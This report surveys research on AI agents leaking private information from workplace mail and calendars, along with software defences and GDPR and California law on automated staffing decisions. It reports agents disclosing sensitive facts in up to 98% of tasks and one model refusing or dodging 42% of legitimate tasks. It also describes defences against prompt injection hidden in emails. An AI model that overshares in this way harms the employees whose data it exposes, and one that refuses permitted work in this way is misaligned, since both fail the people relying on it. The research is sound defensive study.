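Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft and Huazhong University of Science and Technology built 125 simulated office tasks for *CI-Work* to measure what AI agents disclose from the data they can read. In each task, an employee asks an agent to send something to a named person, such as feedback to a programmer or a proposal to a landlord. The researchers wrote 25 of the tasks by hand and generated the other 100 with a language model. The tasks divide equally among messages to superiors, junior staff, peers, other departments and outsiders.

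Each task normally has four essential items, which the recipient needs, and four sensitive items, which the recipient should not get. Both kinds are on the same topic, so a search for one also brings up the other. The model GPT-5.2 simulated the mail server, chat and calendar by generating documents that contained the items. After the agent sent its message, GPT-5.2 also judged which items the message disclosed.

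Let S be the sensitive items in a task and E the essential ones, and let d(e) be 1 if the message discloses item e and 0 if it does not. The three measures are:

leakage = (sum of d(e) over S) / |S|

violation = 1 if d(e) = 1 for any item in S, otherwise 0

conveyance = (sum of d(e) over E) / |E|

An agent that passes on three essential items and one sensitive item scores 25% for leakage, 1 for violation and 75% for conveyance. The averages for the nine models were:

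| Model | Leakage | Violation | Conveyance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | 15.8% | 53.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.4% | 21.3% | 76.9% |
| GPT-4o | 8.8% | 21.3% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.1% | 25.9% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5 | 11.2% | 27.8% | 93.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 14.6% | 31.1% | 96.2% |
| o3 | 13.4% | 32.2% | 92.8% |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 22.0% | 42.6% | 87.7% |
| Grok-3 | 26.7% | 50.9% | 95.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest violation rate, but it left out nearly half of the information its recipients needed. Models that conveyed more of it also tended to commit more violations, though the correlation was moderate (r = 0.39). GPT-4.1 conveyed as much as Grok-3 with half as many violations, so a model can commit fewer violations without conveying less.

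Across the models, messages to superiors disclosed significantly more than messages to junior staff, and messages to outsiders generally disclosed the least. GPT-5 committed violations in 36% of messages to superiors, 42% to peers and 17% to outsiders. Each group had only about 25 tasks, so a gap of a few points for one model means little. Still, superiors were among the groups where the models did badly, and an assistant that tells managers about their staff is writing to superiors.

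### What made disclosure more likely

Users can unintentionally push an agent into disclosing too much. When Fu and colleagues reworded the requests to GPT-5 to ask for a thorough message with all the relevant context, violations rose substantially. In a second version, the user listed particular things to include, and the violation rate nearly doubled. The second result is harder to interpret because the user may have asked for the disclosure. In the printed example, the user tells the agent to mention to a programmer that management has discussed a performance plan for him. An agent that complies has followed an unwise order, which is a different fault from volunteering the information. In both versions, GPT-5 also conveyed less of the essential content.

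Among three sizes of GPT-4.1, the larger models conveyed more information but also leaked more. Fu and colleagues suggest that small models leak less because they miss sensitive details in long documents, while large models find those details and go further to satisfy the user. Giving GPT-5 more time to reason reduced violations only slightly.

Violations increased and conveyance fell as the number of items rose from one of each kind to twelve, which is still far fewer than a real mailbox holds. However, each message gave away a smaller share of the sensitive items.

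These rates do not predict how often an agent would embarrass the Dublin firm, because half the items in every task were traps, surely more than an ordinary search returns. The labels and the judge were also imperfect. Three office workers checked a fifth of the tasks, and each agreed with between 82.5% and 95% of the labels, so some "violations" are disclosures that a reasonable colleague would accept. On whether a message had used a sensitive item, the judge differed from the majority of the workers 43 times, and in 38 of those cases it had missed a disclosure. Fu and colleagues therefore treat their leakage rates as a lower bound. The missed disclosures support this, but the doubtful labels could make the rates too high.

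### Newer models

The models in CI-Work date from 2024 and 2025. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 agents using more recent models on 117 everyday tasks in an invented set of personal apps. On average, the agents disclosed something they should have withheld in 67.9% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 13.7% of tasks and included everything required in 81.2%. GPT-5.4's disclosure rate was almost as low, at 18.8%, but it refused or dodged 41.9% of the tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best at including what was required, but it also had the highest disclosure rate, at 98.3%.

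For most of this test, the agents received the contents of the apps as text. When Claude Opus 4.7 had to work through the apps itself, it disclosed too much in 6 of the 14 runs that produced a message. In one of those six, a user asked it to send a colleague the remaining items on a to-do list, and it sent all twelve, including those about the vet and the plumber. Many people would say the user had asked for all twelve.

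*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested even newer models on 936 tasks across 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack and a calendar. It covered eight models in four agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code made prohibited disclosures in 32.5% of tasks, the lowest rate, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's framework made them in 94.4%, the highest. All twelve combinations of model and framework tested completed at least 93% of the tasks.

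The newer tests show that current models still disclose too much and that the choice of product makes a large difference. The framework an agent runs in also matters, as Claude Opus 5 disclosed too much in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in OpenClaw instead of Claude Code. The tests don't show that agents have become less discreet since GPT-5, because the researchers deliberately sought failures. Guo and colleagues reworded the requests to tempt agents into oversharing, then kept only tasks in which another agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, had already disclosed something. Goel and Gurevych also searched for tasks that made agents fail, and they advise reading their rates as a ranking.

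On average, the agents disclosed 17.1% of the protected credit-card details and 29.4% of social security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. Protected information leaked more often from the calendar than from any other application. Much of what staff would want kept private is ordinary information like bookings and preferences. A detail such as "leaves early on Thursdays" contains no number or medical term that would mark it as private.

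### Disclosures that add up over time

An agent that is discreet in one message may still disclose private facts over a year of messages. In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) studied assistants that remember facts about a user from earlier conversations. They invented ten people with about 147 facts each, such as an income, a divorce case number or a change of medication. Each person had about 46 messages to send to recipients such as a landlord, a doctor or a bank. The same fact could be necessary in one message and improper in another.

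Their main measure is the share of a person's facts that the model ever reveals to someone who should not have them. For GPT-5, this was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after forty. When the researchers ran each request five times, it reached 25.1%, because the model revealed different facts on different runs. If a model has probability p of revealing a fact in one draft, its probability of revealing it at least once in n drafts is

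1 − (1 − p)^n

so a 5% risk per draft becomes 23% over five. Guo and colleagues found the same effect in their newer agents, where five runs raised the best combination's rate from 32.5% to 46.0%. A vendor's single demonstration of a discreet answer is therefore weak evidence.

GPT-5 usually chose the right subject but then gave too much detail. When it wrote to a university's financial aid office, it shared 82% of the financial facts the office needed and 14% of those it should have withheld. The exact figures call for some caution because, as *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) points out, much of the released data lacks labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

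### Prompts and training as remedies

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent to be careful. Fu and colleagues tested two such instructions on GPT-5. A general instruction to withhold sensitive information cut the violation rate from 27.8% to 21.3% but also reduced conveyance from 93.0% to 81.0%. An instruction to consider the sender's and recipient's roles, and whether each item was appropriate to share between them, reduced violations to 22.1% and conveyance to 84.9%. Over 125 tasks, the second instruction prevented about seven violations but led the agent to omit about forty essential items. Whether this is a good trade depends on the items, because a recipient can ask for a missing meeting date but nobody can take back a disclosed diagnosis.

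Goel and Gurevych had much better results with a similar idea. They made three newer models name the recipient, and the norms for that recipient, before writing. Among tasks the models attempted, disclosures fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, while the share of all tasks in which the message included everything required rose from 63.2% to 86.3%. One likely reason for the rise is that GPT-5.4 safely completed tasks it had previously refused. The private details were probably also easier to recognise, since a vet's appointment is irrelevant to a colleague, whereas a company's highest acceptable rent is relevant to a negotiation with its landlord. The firm should use such an instruction, but test it on its own types of message before relying on it.

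Reinforcement learning can change the model itself. The model produces many answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (Lan, Inan and colleagues, 2025) applies this to disclosure. Its method, CI-RL, rewards an answer for including listed words that the task requires and for leaving out listed words that the task forbids. Matching words is a crude test, because a program that looks for "back operation" would miss "surgery on his spine".

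Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyAlign*, used people's judgements instead. They had 599 people compare 1,350 pairs of agents' messages, mark what each message wrongly disclosed or left out, and explain why. During training, a second model read these comments on a task before scoring new answers to it. The results on 200 separate tasks, as judged by two larger models that also saw people's comments, were:

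| Model | Disclosed too much | Left out something needed | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, a small model | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| The same after CI-RL | 38.3% | 61.5% | 21.9% |
| The same after training with people's comments | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.3% | 18.3% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5.5 with a privacy instruction | 14.5% | 17.5% | 70.7% |

CI-RL reduced the small model's disclosures partly by making its answers less informative. Training with people's comments halved disclosures without making the answers less informative, but the model still did much worse than GPT-5.5, which is far more capable and had no such training. A later method, in *It Takes Two* (2026), kept a small model's violations on CIMemories below 5% after 48 tasks, compared with about 21% with CI-RL and 26% with neither method. This measure counts only disclosures, so a model can score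 better by saying less.

Fine-tuning can also make a model disclose more private information. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes a model that developers fine-tuned to be more helpful. It then began disclosing private facts from its memory where they were irrelevant, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A firm that adapts a model to its own email should repeat its disclosure tests afterwards, even if none of the changes concerned privacy.

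All of these methods are limited because people disagree about what is appropriate to disclose. Two of Tamber and colleagues' annotators agreed only 78% of the time on whether a message disclosed too much. A model could follow one person's norms perfectly and still offend another, so the firm needs some control outside the model to prevent disclosures it considers unacceptable.

### When a norm and the law disagree

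A violation in these tests is a breach of a norm, which may or may not also breach the GDPR. In one of Fu and colleagues' examples, an agent negotiating an office lease told the landlord the highest rent the company would accept and the price at which it would walk away. That is a serious indiscretion in a negotiation, but the GDPR does not apply because these figures relate to a company and identify no person. Many of the sensitive items in CI-Work are business secrets like these.

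A disclosure can also breach the GDPR when everyone involved welcomes it. Suppose the agent tells the tester's twelve teammates that his back operation went well and invites them to sign a card. Everyone in the office does this for colleagues, and he would be pleased. The message still contains health data, so the firm needs an exception under Article 9. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the Court of Justice held that a web page's mention of a colleague's injured foot was health data under the GDPR's predecessor. The tester has not given explicit consent, and the exception for employment law covers administering his sick leave but not a card. The firm would therefore probably be in breach, though a complaint is unlikely.

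Norms and the law also diverge because the GDPR covers how the assistant obtained the information as well as what it discloses. Telling a manager that an engineer is free in March breaks no workplace norm, but the assistant may have learned it from an index that the firm had no lawful basis to build. California's test is closer to Nissenbaum's theory because it depends on what people reasonably expect, so evidence that a disclosure broke a workplace norm would help to show that it failed the test.

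Guo and colleagues tied each protected item to a provision of one of seven privacy laws and had a language model check the match. They report that agents broke the GDPR's broad rules, such as Article 6 on legal grounds and Article 32 on security, more often than Article 9 on special category data. This fits the finding that agents recognise conventionally sensitive facts better than ordinary ones. The results do not establish that the agents' disclosures were illegal, because whether a firm has a legal ground depends on facts that are not in an email.

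The email to the hospital's IT manager breaks both kinds of rule. It discloses an operation that the tester told his team lead about in confidence, and it fails data minimisation and Article 9 of the GDPR because the customer needed only a new date. The firm can satisfy both with a rule that customers learn the new date, teammates learn when he is away, and only his team lead and the personnel department learn why.

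## Enforcing purpose limits in software

Suppose a firm lets a customer learn the new date of a site visit but not the reason for the change. This rule depends on why each person needs the information, which file permissions do not record. To enforce a purpose limit, the firm has to attach the purpose to the data in a form that a program can check. The purpose has to stay attached when the assistant copies, summarises or combines the data.

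### Attaching purposes to data

In 2002, IBM researchers proposed a first version of software that enforces purpose limits. They called it a Hippocratic database, after the oath in which doctors promise to keep patients' secrets. It stores purposes and consent with the data and checks them at each access, according to the survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026).

Ji-Won Byun and Ninghui Li developed the idea into purpose-based access control, which they set out in 2008. Each data item has lists of allowed and prohibited purposes. The purposes form a tree, so permission for "project delivery" also covers narrower purposes such as "site visits". A user states a purpose with each query, and the database checks whether that user may claim it. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) identifies the two mechanisms that enforce these limits as conditional roles, which depend on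 facts about the user as well as a job title, and query modification, which rewrites the query to exclude data the purpose does not cover. If a manager requested calendars for scheduling, the rewritten query could return event times without titles.

The database makes this check once, when it releases the data. The assistant can then put the times into a summary and save it in a shared folder, where someone can use it for appraisals next month without querying the database.

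### The rule for combined data

Information flow control keeps checking after the data have left. It labels each item, works out a label for everything derived from that item, and blocks any use or transfer that the label forbids. Dorothy Denning set out the mathematics in 1976. Applied to purposes, the core rule is that data derived from several sources may be used only for the purposes that all of them allow. If P(x) is the set of purposes allowed for x, and the assistant derives z from sources x₁ to xₙ, then:

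P(z) = P(x₁) ∩ P(x₂) ∩ … ∩ P(xₙ)

If the firm allows an email to be used for project delivery and security, and a calendar entry for scheduling and project delivery, a summary of both may be used only for project delivery, the only purpose they share. The manager of the hospital project can read the summary, but the security team cannot, even though it could have read the email alone.

Now the assistant adds a note from the personnel department that is allowed only for {HR case}. The summary's label becomes

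{project delivery} ∩ {HR case} = ∅

and nobody may use it for anything, including the HR case. That is a sensible result if the summary repeats the note. But the rule gives the same result if the assistant read the note, found it irrelevant and used none of it.

Adding a source can shrink the set of permitted purposes but never enlarge it, so a longer prompt is more likely to lose a purpose it needs. If one passage in fifty lacks the purpose "project delivery", and the passages are independent, a prompt of thirty passages has a probability of 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%, of containing at least one that lacks it. Nearly half of the manager's questions would then produce an answer he is not allowed to see.

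The firm can accept the blocking, or it can remove the personnel note before the assistant reads it, though the answer may then recommend an engineer who is about to be suspended. Otherwise it needs a trusted step that relaxes the label, called declassification. For example, a small program could read a calendar entry titled "physio" and return only the word "busy". The firm would have decided in advance that "busy" may be used for project delivery even though the title may not. If the program returns the title by mistake, the title will carry a label that permits its use.

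### Meta's Policy Zones

Meta uses information flow control on a very large scale in a system called Policy Zones. The public account of the system comes from Meta and its engineers, who have described how much data it handles but not how often its labels are wrong or how much legitimate work it blocks.

In August 2024 Meta explained why its earlier method, "point checking", had failed. Programmers wrote a test at each place where code processed restricted data, or put an access list on each dataset. Staff had to audit the tests again whenever the code changed. The access lists worked only if every dataset served a single purpose, so Meta had to keep data for different purposes physically apart. Meta also struggled to control programs that read one dataset and wrote their results to another. It added maps of which datasets fed which, but people still had to audit many of them individually.

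Policy Zones moves the label along with the data. Meta illustrates this with an invented rule that banana data may go into smoothies and fruit baskets but not banana bread. A web request loads data from the banana database, and Policy Zones reports a violation because the request's purpose is unknown. An engineer labels the request, which puts it and the functions it calls inside a "zone". Policy Zones then flags two logs to which the request copies banana data. The engineer labels one log and stops the request from copying banana data to the other.

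Up to this point, the system logs violations without blocking them. Blocking them from the first day could have broken working products. Once engineers have dealt with all the violations, they switch on enforcement, and Policy Zones blocks any new code that sends banana data out of the zone. An employer could easily copy this step by running purpose checks in logging mode for a month and reviewing what they would have blocked.

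In Meta's data warehouse, which holds data for analysis and AI training, most jobs are queries written in SQL, a database language. Software reads each query to find which tables feed which, and the output must be at least as restricted as its sources. In July 2025 Meta reported that Policy Zones checked tens of millions of these flows a day. In AI training, the data's label passes to the training job and then to the finished model, so a spam filter trained on message delivery times carries the label for messaging data. Engineers can override the labels that the system infers for a training job, so Meta has to trust them as well as the software.

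In a 2025 talk, *Purpose Limitation with Policy Zones*, Marsala, a Meta engineer, listed three early approaches that did not work: passing policies automatically from one service to the next, using a single policy for every privacy requirement, and running all checks at one chokepoint in front of the data stores. Each had looked sound and made the system faster to build, but gaps that appeared later forced a redesign.

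Meta also replaced an expressive policy language with plain labels such as "MESSAGING_DATA", because engineers could not work out why the language had blocked them. It moved the exceptions into a separate process called reclassification, which is again the trusted step. Without reclassification, one incidental read of restricted data would restrict every dataset derived from the result, a problem known as label creep. Meta permits it only under set rules, for instance after an expert review or a differentially private calculation.

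Policy Zones still cannot follow some warehouse code that is not written in SQL, and Meta keeps the data for that code in separate silos. Integration took years, and a complex requirement can take hundreds or thousands of engineers. *Policy Zones* (Waye, 2025), another talk by a Meta engineer, still listed translating privacy restrictions into code among the challenges. The system did not prevent Meta from exposing its employee-tracking data to its own staff in 2026, but Meta's accounts of the system predate the tracking programme, so it is unclear from them whether Policy Zones covered it.

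### Why language models strain the method

Software can read an SQL query and list the tables behind each output. It cannot reliably list the passages behind a paragraph written by a language model. The model may, for example, take in thirty passages at once and draw on all of them or only two.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other organisations, concludes that, for now, a system has to assume that an output carries the labels of all its inputs. Labels then accumulate until all data carries every label, which the paper calls label explosion. If the labels record permitted purposes, an output can be used only for purposes that all its inputs allow, and soon none remain.

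The paper proposes three lines of research. Software might estimate how much information each source contributed, instead of treating a label as either present or absent. It might remove one source at a time and measure how the model's actions change. Researchers might also trace each source's influence inside the model. None of these is yet a method that an employer could show to a regulator.

### Separating planning from reading

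Designs from 2025 and 2026 accept that the model mixes its inputs, and control what each model gets to read. FIDES, from Microsoft, is described by its developers Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. If a team lead asked it to summarise this week's hospital emails and send them to her manager, it would work roughly like this:

1. An ordinary program fetches the emails and labels them. It keeps the labels outside the model, which cannot change them.
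2. The program stores the text under a name such as "emails_1" and shows the planning model only that name.
3. The planning model asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarise "emails_1". The program stores the summary under another name and gives it the combined label of everything that went into it.
4. The planning model asks to send the summary. The program compares the label with the firm's policy and either sends the message or refuses.

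The planning model never reads the emails, so their labels do not spread to the rest of its work. If it needs a fact about them, such as whether one contains a meeting request, it can restrict the second model to answering yes or no.

FIDES labels data with permitted readers rather than purposes, so only people who may read all the sources may read a summary of them. The purpose rule has the same form, so a firm could replace readers with purposes in the labels without changing the rest of the system.

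Google DeepMind's CaMeL separates the two jobs more strictly. Its planning model writes a program from the user's request before the system opens any mail, so nothing in the mail can alter the plan. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes how the system then checks each tool call against the origin and context of the data. This can stop an agent that has permission to send email from emailing confidential text.

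Both teams were mainly trying to stop hostile text in an email or web page from hijacking an agent. They tested their designs on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks with attacks hidden in the data. With policy checks on, no attack broke FIDES's rules, but the checks had a cost even when nobody was attacking. These are the shares of tasks that agents running GPT-4o completed:

| Agent | Email, calendar and files | Travel | Banking | Slack |
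|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no label checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Label checks halved the ordinary agent's performance on email and calendar tasks, and FIDES recovered more than half of the loss. FIDES did worse on travel tasks because GPT-4o often mishandled the stored names. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, its travel score rose to 68%.

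CaMeL's results also depend heavily on the model. Its published scores, which *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reproduces, were 53.8% on office tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 81.4% with o4-mini, but 1.4% and 74.3% on travel tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) compared CaMeL with a rival system on 97 tasks without attacks. CaMeL completed 29 and the rival completed 59. The rival's developers ran the test, so they had an interest in the result, and they ran CaMeL through their own adapter, which can lose tasks that the original would have completed. CaMeL also costs more to run than an unprotected agent. On the median task, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times the input text and 2.73 times the output.

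Today's models would probably complete more of these tasks. The larger uncertainty for an employer is how purpose labels would change the results, since the tests enforced rules about untrusted text and permitted readers. Purpose labels would block different tasks, and perhaps more of them, because an ordinary mailbox mixes purposes far more than AgentDojo does.

Later designs fill some gaps. *SPA* (2026) tracks labels in agents that keep data from one question to the next. *APPA* (2026) handles tools that nobody has labelled yet by recording which sources are unresolved and treating them conservatively. Both keep the strict rule for combined data.

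### Asking a person to relax the label

An agent that stops at a forbidden step can ask its user what to do. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that agents should be compared on this basis, because companies already make ordinary agents ask before consequential actions. Their agent, Prudentia, is built on FIDES and knows the policies in advance, so it can take them into account when planning. Running o4-mini on AgentDojo, Prudentia completed 73.2% of tasks with about 19 approvals in total, compared with 75.7% and about 37 approvals for FIDES.

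Prudentia lets a user vouch for a piece of untrusted text, after which the agent can act on it freely. Kolluri and colleagues considered letting users relax confidentiality labels in the same way but decided against it, because whether a disclosure is proper depends so much on the situation. Instead, the user approves each tool call separately.

That is reasonable for an assistant that handles its user's own mail. In the staffing assistant, however, the manager who wants the information would click "approve", and the engineer it concerns would not be asked. A manager in a hurry would also probably approve nearly every request. The firm should send such requests to someone with no stake in the answer, or refuse them by default.

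### Influence that leaves no text behind

An assistant can use forbidden information without repeating it. If it leaves the engineer off the list for the hospital project because it read about her Thursday physiotherapy, the manager sees five other names and no mention of the physiotherapy.

Costa and colleagues acknowledge a gap of this kind in FIDES. It tracks data that move directly from one place to another, but someone who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may infer something about the data behind those choices. Preventing this would mean forbidding almost any visible action after the agent had read something confidential.

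*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general limit, using the example of a scheduling assistant that may share when its user is free or busy, but not why. If the assistant offers Tuesday, that looks permissible whether or not the reason for Wednesday's appointment influenced it. A monitor that judges one run at a time cannot detect such influence without also raising false alarms. It has to compare runs in which only the hidden reason differs. For the staffing assistant, that means asking the same question twice, changing the engineer's reason for her absences in between, and checking whether her place on the list moves.

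### Turning a request into a checked program

The designs so far take the list of permitted purposes as given. *Purpose IR* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit from the user's request. When someone asks "Do I have a meeting reminder?", the agent may need to read a notification containing a sender, a place and a phone number. The user asked only for a yes or no, so that is all the agent should keep in its notes or pass to another agent.

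A small language model reads the request, but not the mail, and proposes what the task needs. Ordinary software turns the proposal into a short program that specifies what the agent may look up, how it may combine the results and which results may be kept. The software rejects programs that break its rules and keeps nothing if the evidence is missing or ambiguous.

In 1,200 test cases, this method produced a result that was both private and useful 83.3% of the time, compared with 55.8% for a version of FIDES adapted to the test and 23.9% for an agent with no protection. The method is weakest at translating ordinary language. On 300 separate, more complicated requests, the small model led to a program with the intended meaning only 194 times, while a much larger model did so 288 times. The mistakes on these requests led to wrong or missing answers but exposed no private data.

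Even a perfect translation of a request into a program would capture only the purpose of the person asking. A manager who wants to know which engineers answer email most slowly would get a program that correctly ranks them. The firm therefore still needs its own list of permitted purposes, and it needs to check each request against that list before the request is translated.

### Relabelled purposes

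A manager who knows such a list exists can type "for project staffing" in front of any question. Das (2026), in *Data-Purpose Laundering Prevention*, uses the term "purpose laundering" for obtaining data under one stated purpose and using them for another. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. It is dated September 2026, expires in March 2027 and is not an IETF standard. Das is an independent inventor who reserves patent rights in the design.

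Das notes that most systems record a purpose as text written by whoever wants the data. This text is "evidence of intent, not proof of authority". The draft proposes checking each request against records that the requester cannot edit. For example, before a shop's software releases a customer's address for a delivery, it confirms that the request comes from the delivery service, that the order exists, that the address belongs to the order and that the named courier has the job. An advertising system that labels its request "delivery" fails because the checks don't use the label.

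The restriction also applies to derived data. The software blocks the advertising system from storing "high-income household", a guess based on the address, even though the text does not contain the address. This works only if the program that made the guess cannot remove the record that it was based on the address.

The firm could check a staffing request in a similar way. The system would answer only if the project register showed that the hospital project was open and that this manager ran it, and the answer could go only to the project's staffing page.

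Das reports that a test program refused all 2,000 altered requests, including 500 with a changed purpose. This is evidence that the program follows its own rules, but only on one machine and in tests by its inventor. Das acknowledges that anyone who can alter the records can forge a valid request, and that the design cannot stop an authorised recipient from copying the data elsewhere.

### Who declares the purpose, and whether it is true

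Under the GDPR the controller decides the purposes, but in practice whoever configures the connectors sets the purpose labels. Meta restricts who may create, attach and remove labels. The firm needs similar rules, and should give none of these powers to the managers who query the system.

Some messages do not fit a single purpose label. If the engineer's email moves a site visit and also explains her son's physiotherapy, one label either withholds the details of the site visit or reveals the physiotherapy. Labelling each sentence separately would solve this in principle, but a person or another language model would have to classify millions of sentences. Costa and colleagues assume that labels already exist or that software can infer them. In their example, software treats an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, but an email has no comparable field for its purpose.

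No record can prove that a stated purpose is true. The manager of the hospital project may ask who is free in March because he is drawing up a list of redundancies. Every check passes because he runs the project, the project is open and the question is an ordinary one about staffing. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* acknowledges the same limit in its certificates, which justify one action by an agent but do not prove that later uses of the data are proper. The firm can keep the manager's requests, but people would have to investigate whether they match what he did next.

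Software also cannot decide whether two purposes are legally compatible. It compares their names, whereas Article 6(4) of the GDPR requires a judgement about context, consequences and safeguards. In a purpose tree like Byun and Li's, an administrator could use one line of configuration to place "project staffing" beneath "project delivery", which would make every email labelled for project delivery available for staffing. The administrator would then have decided the most doubtful legal question about the assistant, possibly without a lawyer seeing the change.

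Once somebody has made that judgement properly, labels are a good way to carry it out. The firm could add the "project staffing" label only to project messages written after it announced the assistant. If a regulator later disagreed, the firm could withdraw that purpose from those messages and use the labels to find the summaries and notes the assistant had derived from them.

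## When advice counts as an automated decision

Purpose labels can allow an assistant to advise on staffing, but they don't determine who makes the decision. The firm calls its assistant decision-support software because managers choose who joins each project. That description is hard to defend if a manager accepts every name the assistant suggests without thinking. Both the GDPR and California's regulations have special rules for decisions made by software.

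Suppose three of the firm's managers staff projects with engineers from both offices:

- Conor receives 100 recommendations in a year, looks at each for a few seconds and accepts 97.
- Niamh also accepts 97 of 100, but only after reading the project records and calendar entries behind each one.
- Rory sees a name and a score. The firm considers the evidence too private to show him.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

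Article 22(1) of the GDPR protects people from decisions based "solely" on automated processing, including profiling, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Profiling means using software to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their work performance, health or reliability. The EU's Court of Justice treats this right as a prohibition, so an employer can breach it even if no employee objects.

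There has to be a decision, but it need not be formal. Under Recital 71, a decision "may include a measure", so leaving an engineer off a shortlist could count.

The decision must also be solely automated. The Article 29 Working Party's 2018 guidelines say that an employer cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by adding a token human check. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result, and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's human review of decisions to dismiss drivers was little more than symbolic.

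The significant-effect requirement is the most uncertain one for project staffing. Recital 71 gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. Missing one project probably affects a salaried engineer much less than either of these, but missing every hospital project for two years, and the promotion that usually follows, could well be significant.

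If a staffing decision meets all three conditions, the firm needs an exception under Article 22(2), and none fits. The exceptions for contracts and explicit consent fail for the same reasons that contract and consent failed as grounds under Article 6, and no EU or Irish law authorises software to make the decision. Even if an exception applied, Article 22(4) would forbid a decision based on special category data unless the firm had explicit consent or relied on a law serving a substantial public interest.

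### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

The CJEU's ruling in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA*, concerned the German credit agency of that name. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked the agency for her data, it gave her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

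The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". On those facts, the CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision, because the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, neither SCHUFA nor the bank would have had to explain the refusal properly, because SCHUFA would have said it made no decision and the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

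Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets the judgment as applying even where bank staff were involved, because they almost always followed the scores. That is a fair reading, but the judgment doesn't describe what the staff did with a score, so it doesn't settle the case of someone like Niamh, who examines the evidence and then agrees.

An employer probably can't avoid Article 22 by producing the scores itself. The firm could also argue, though, that *SCHUFA* involved two companies, whereas it controls the assistant and the staffing decision and can explain both.

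The German court found that a poor score nearly always led to the loan being refused. It made no similar finding about good scores and approvals. The equivalent figure for staffing is how often an engineer whom the assistant left out still got the project, which a manager's 97% acceptance rate does not measure.

The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would have loosened Article 22. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban. Ponce Del Castillo reports that the member states' first compromise draft dropped the change. Until the EU agrees a final text, the ban and the *SCHUFA* ruling stand.

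### What explanation the firm owes

Where Article 22 applies, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good.

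The CJEU held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must let her understand which of her data the company used, and how. A complex formula is not enough, nor is a detailed account of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. For a credit profile, it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

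The firm could tell an engineer, for example, that without her Thursday absences the assistant would have ranked her second instead of ninth. To find this out, the firm would have to repeat the question several times with the absences removed. Asking the model why it ranked her ninth is easier, but the model may give a plausible reason that didn't affect the ranking.

If the explanation might reveal a colleague's remarks or the vendor's trade secrets, the firm cannot simply refuse to provide it. It must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the engineer may see.

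### California's test

Under the CPPA's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), software substantially replaces human decisionmaking, and so counts as automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT), when a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. Human involvement, as section 7001(e) defines it, requires a reviewer who:

- knows how to interpret and use the output;
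- reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information;
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

An earlier CPPA draft also covered technology that would "substantially facilitate" a human decision, which would probably have included every staffing assistant. The final rules dropped this wording, according to National Law Review. The CPPA also removed the term "artificial intelligence" to simplify the text, but the rules still cover AI systems that meet the definition.

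The rules apply when a business uses ADMT for a "significant decision". Section 7001(ddd)(4) lists the "allocation or assignment of work for employees", along with hiring, pay, promotion, demotion, suspension and termination. Choosing an engineer for the hospital project is therefore a significant decision in Sacramento, whereas an engineer in Dublin might have to show that not being chosen affected her significantly.

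From 1 January 2027, a business that uses ADMT for such decisions must give staff a pre-use notice. If it already holds their email for another purpose, it must give the notice before the ADMT processes that email. The notice must explain:

- the specific decision, since "to make a significant decision" is too vague;
- which categories of information affect the output, and how the business uses it;
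- the rights to opt out and to get access, and the ban on retaliation;
- how the business would decide about someone who opts out.

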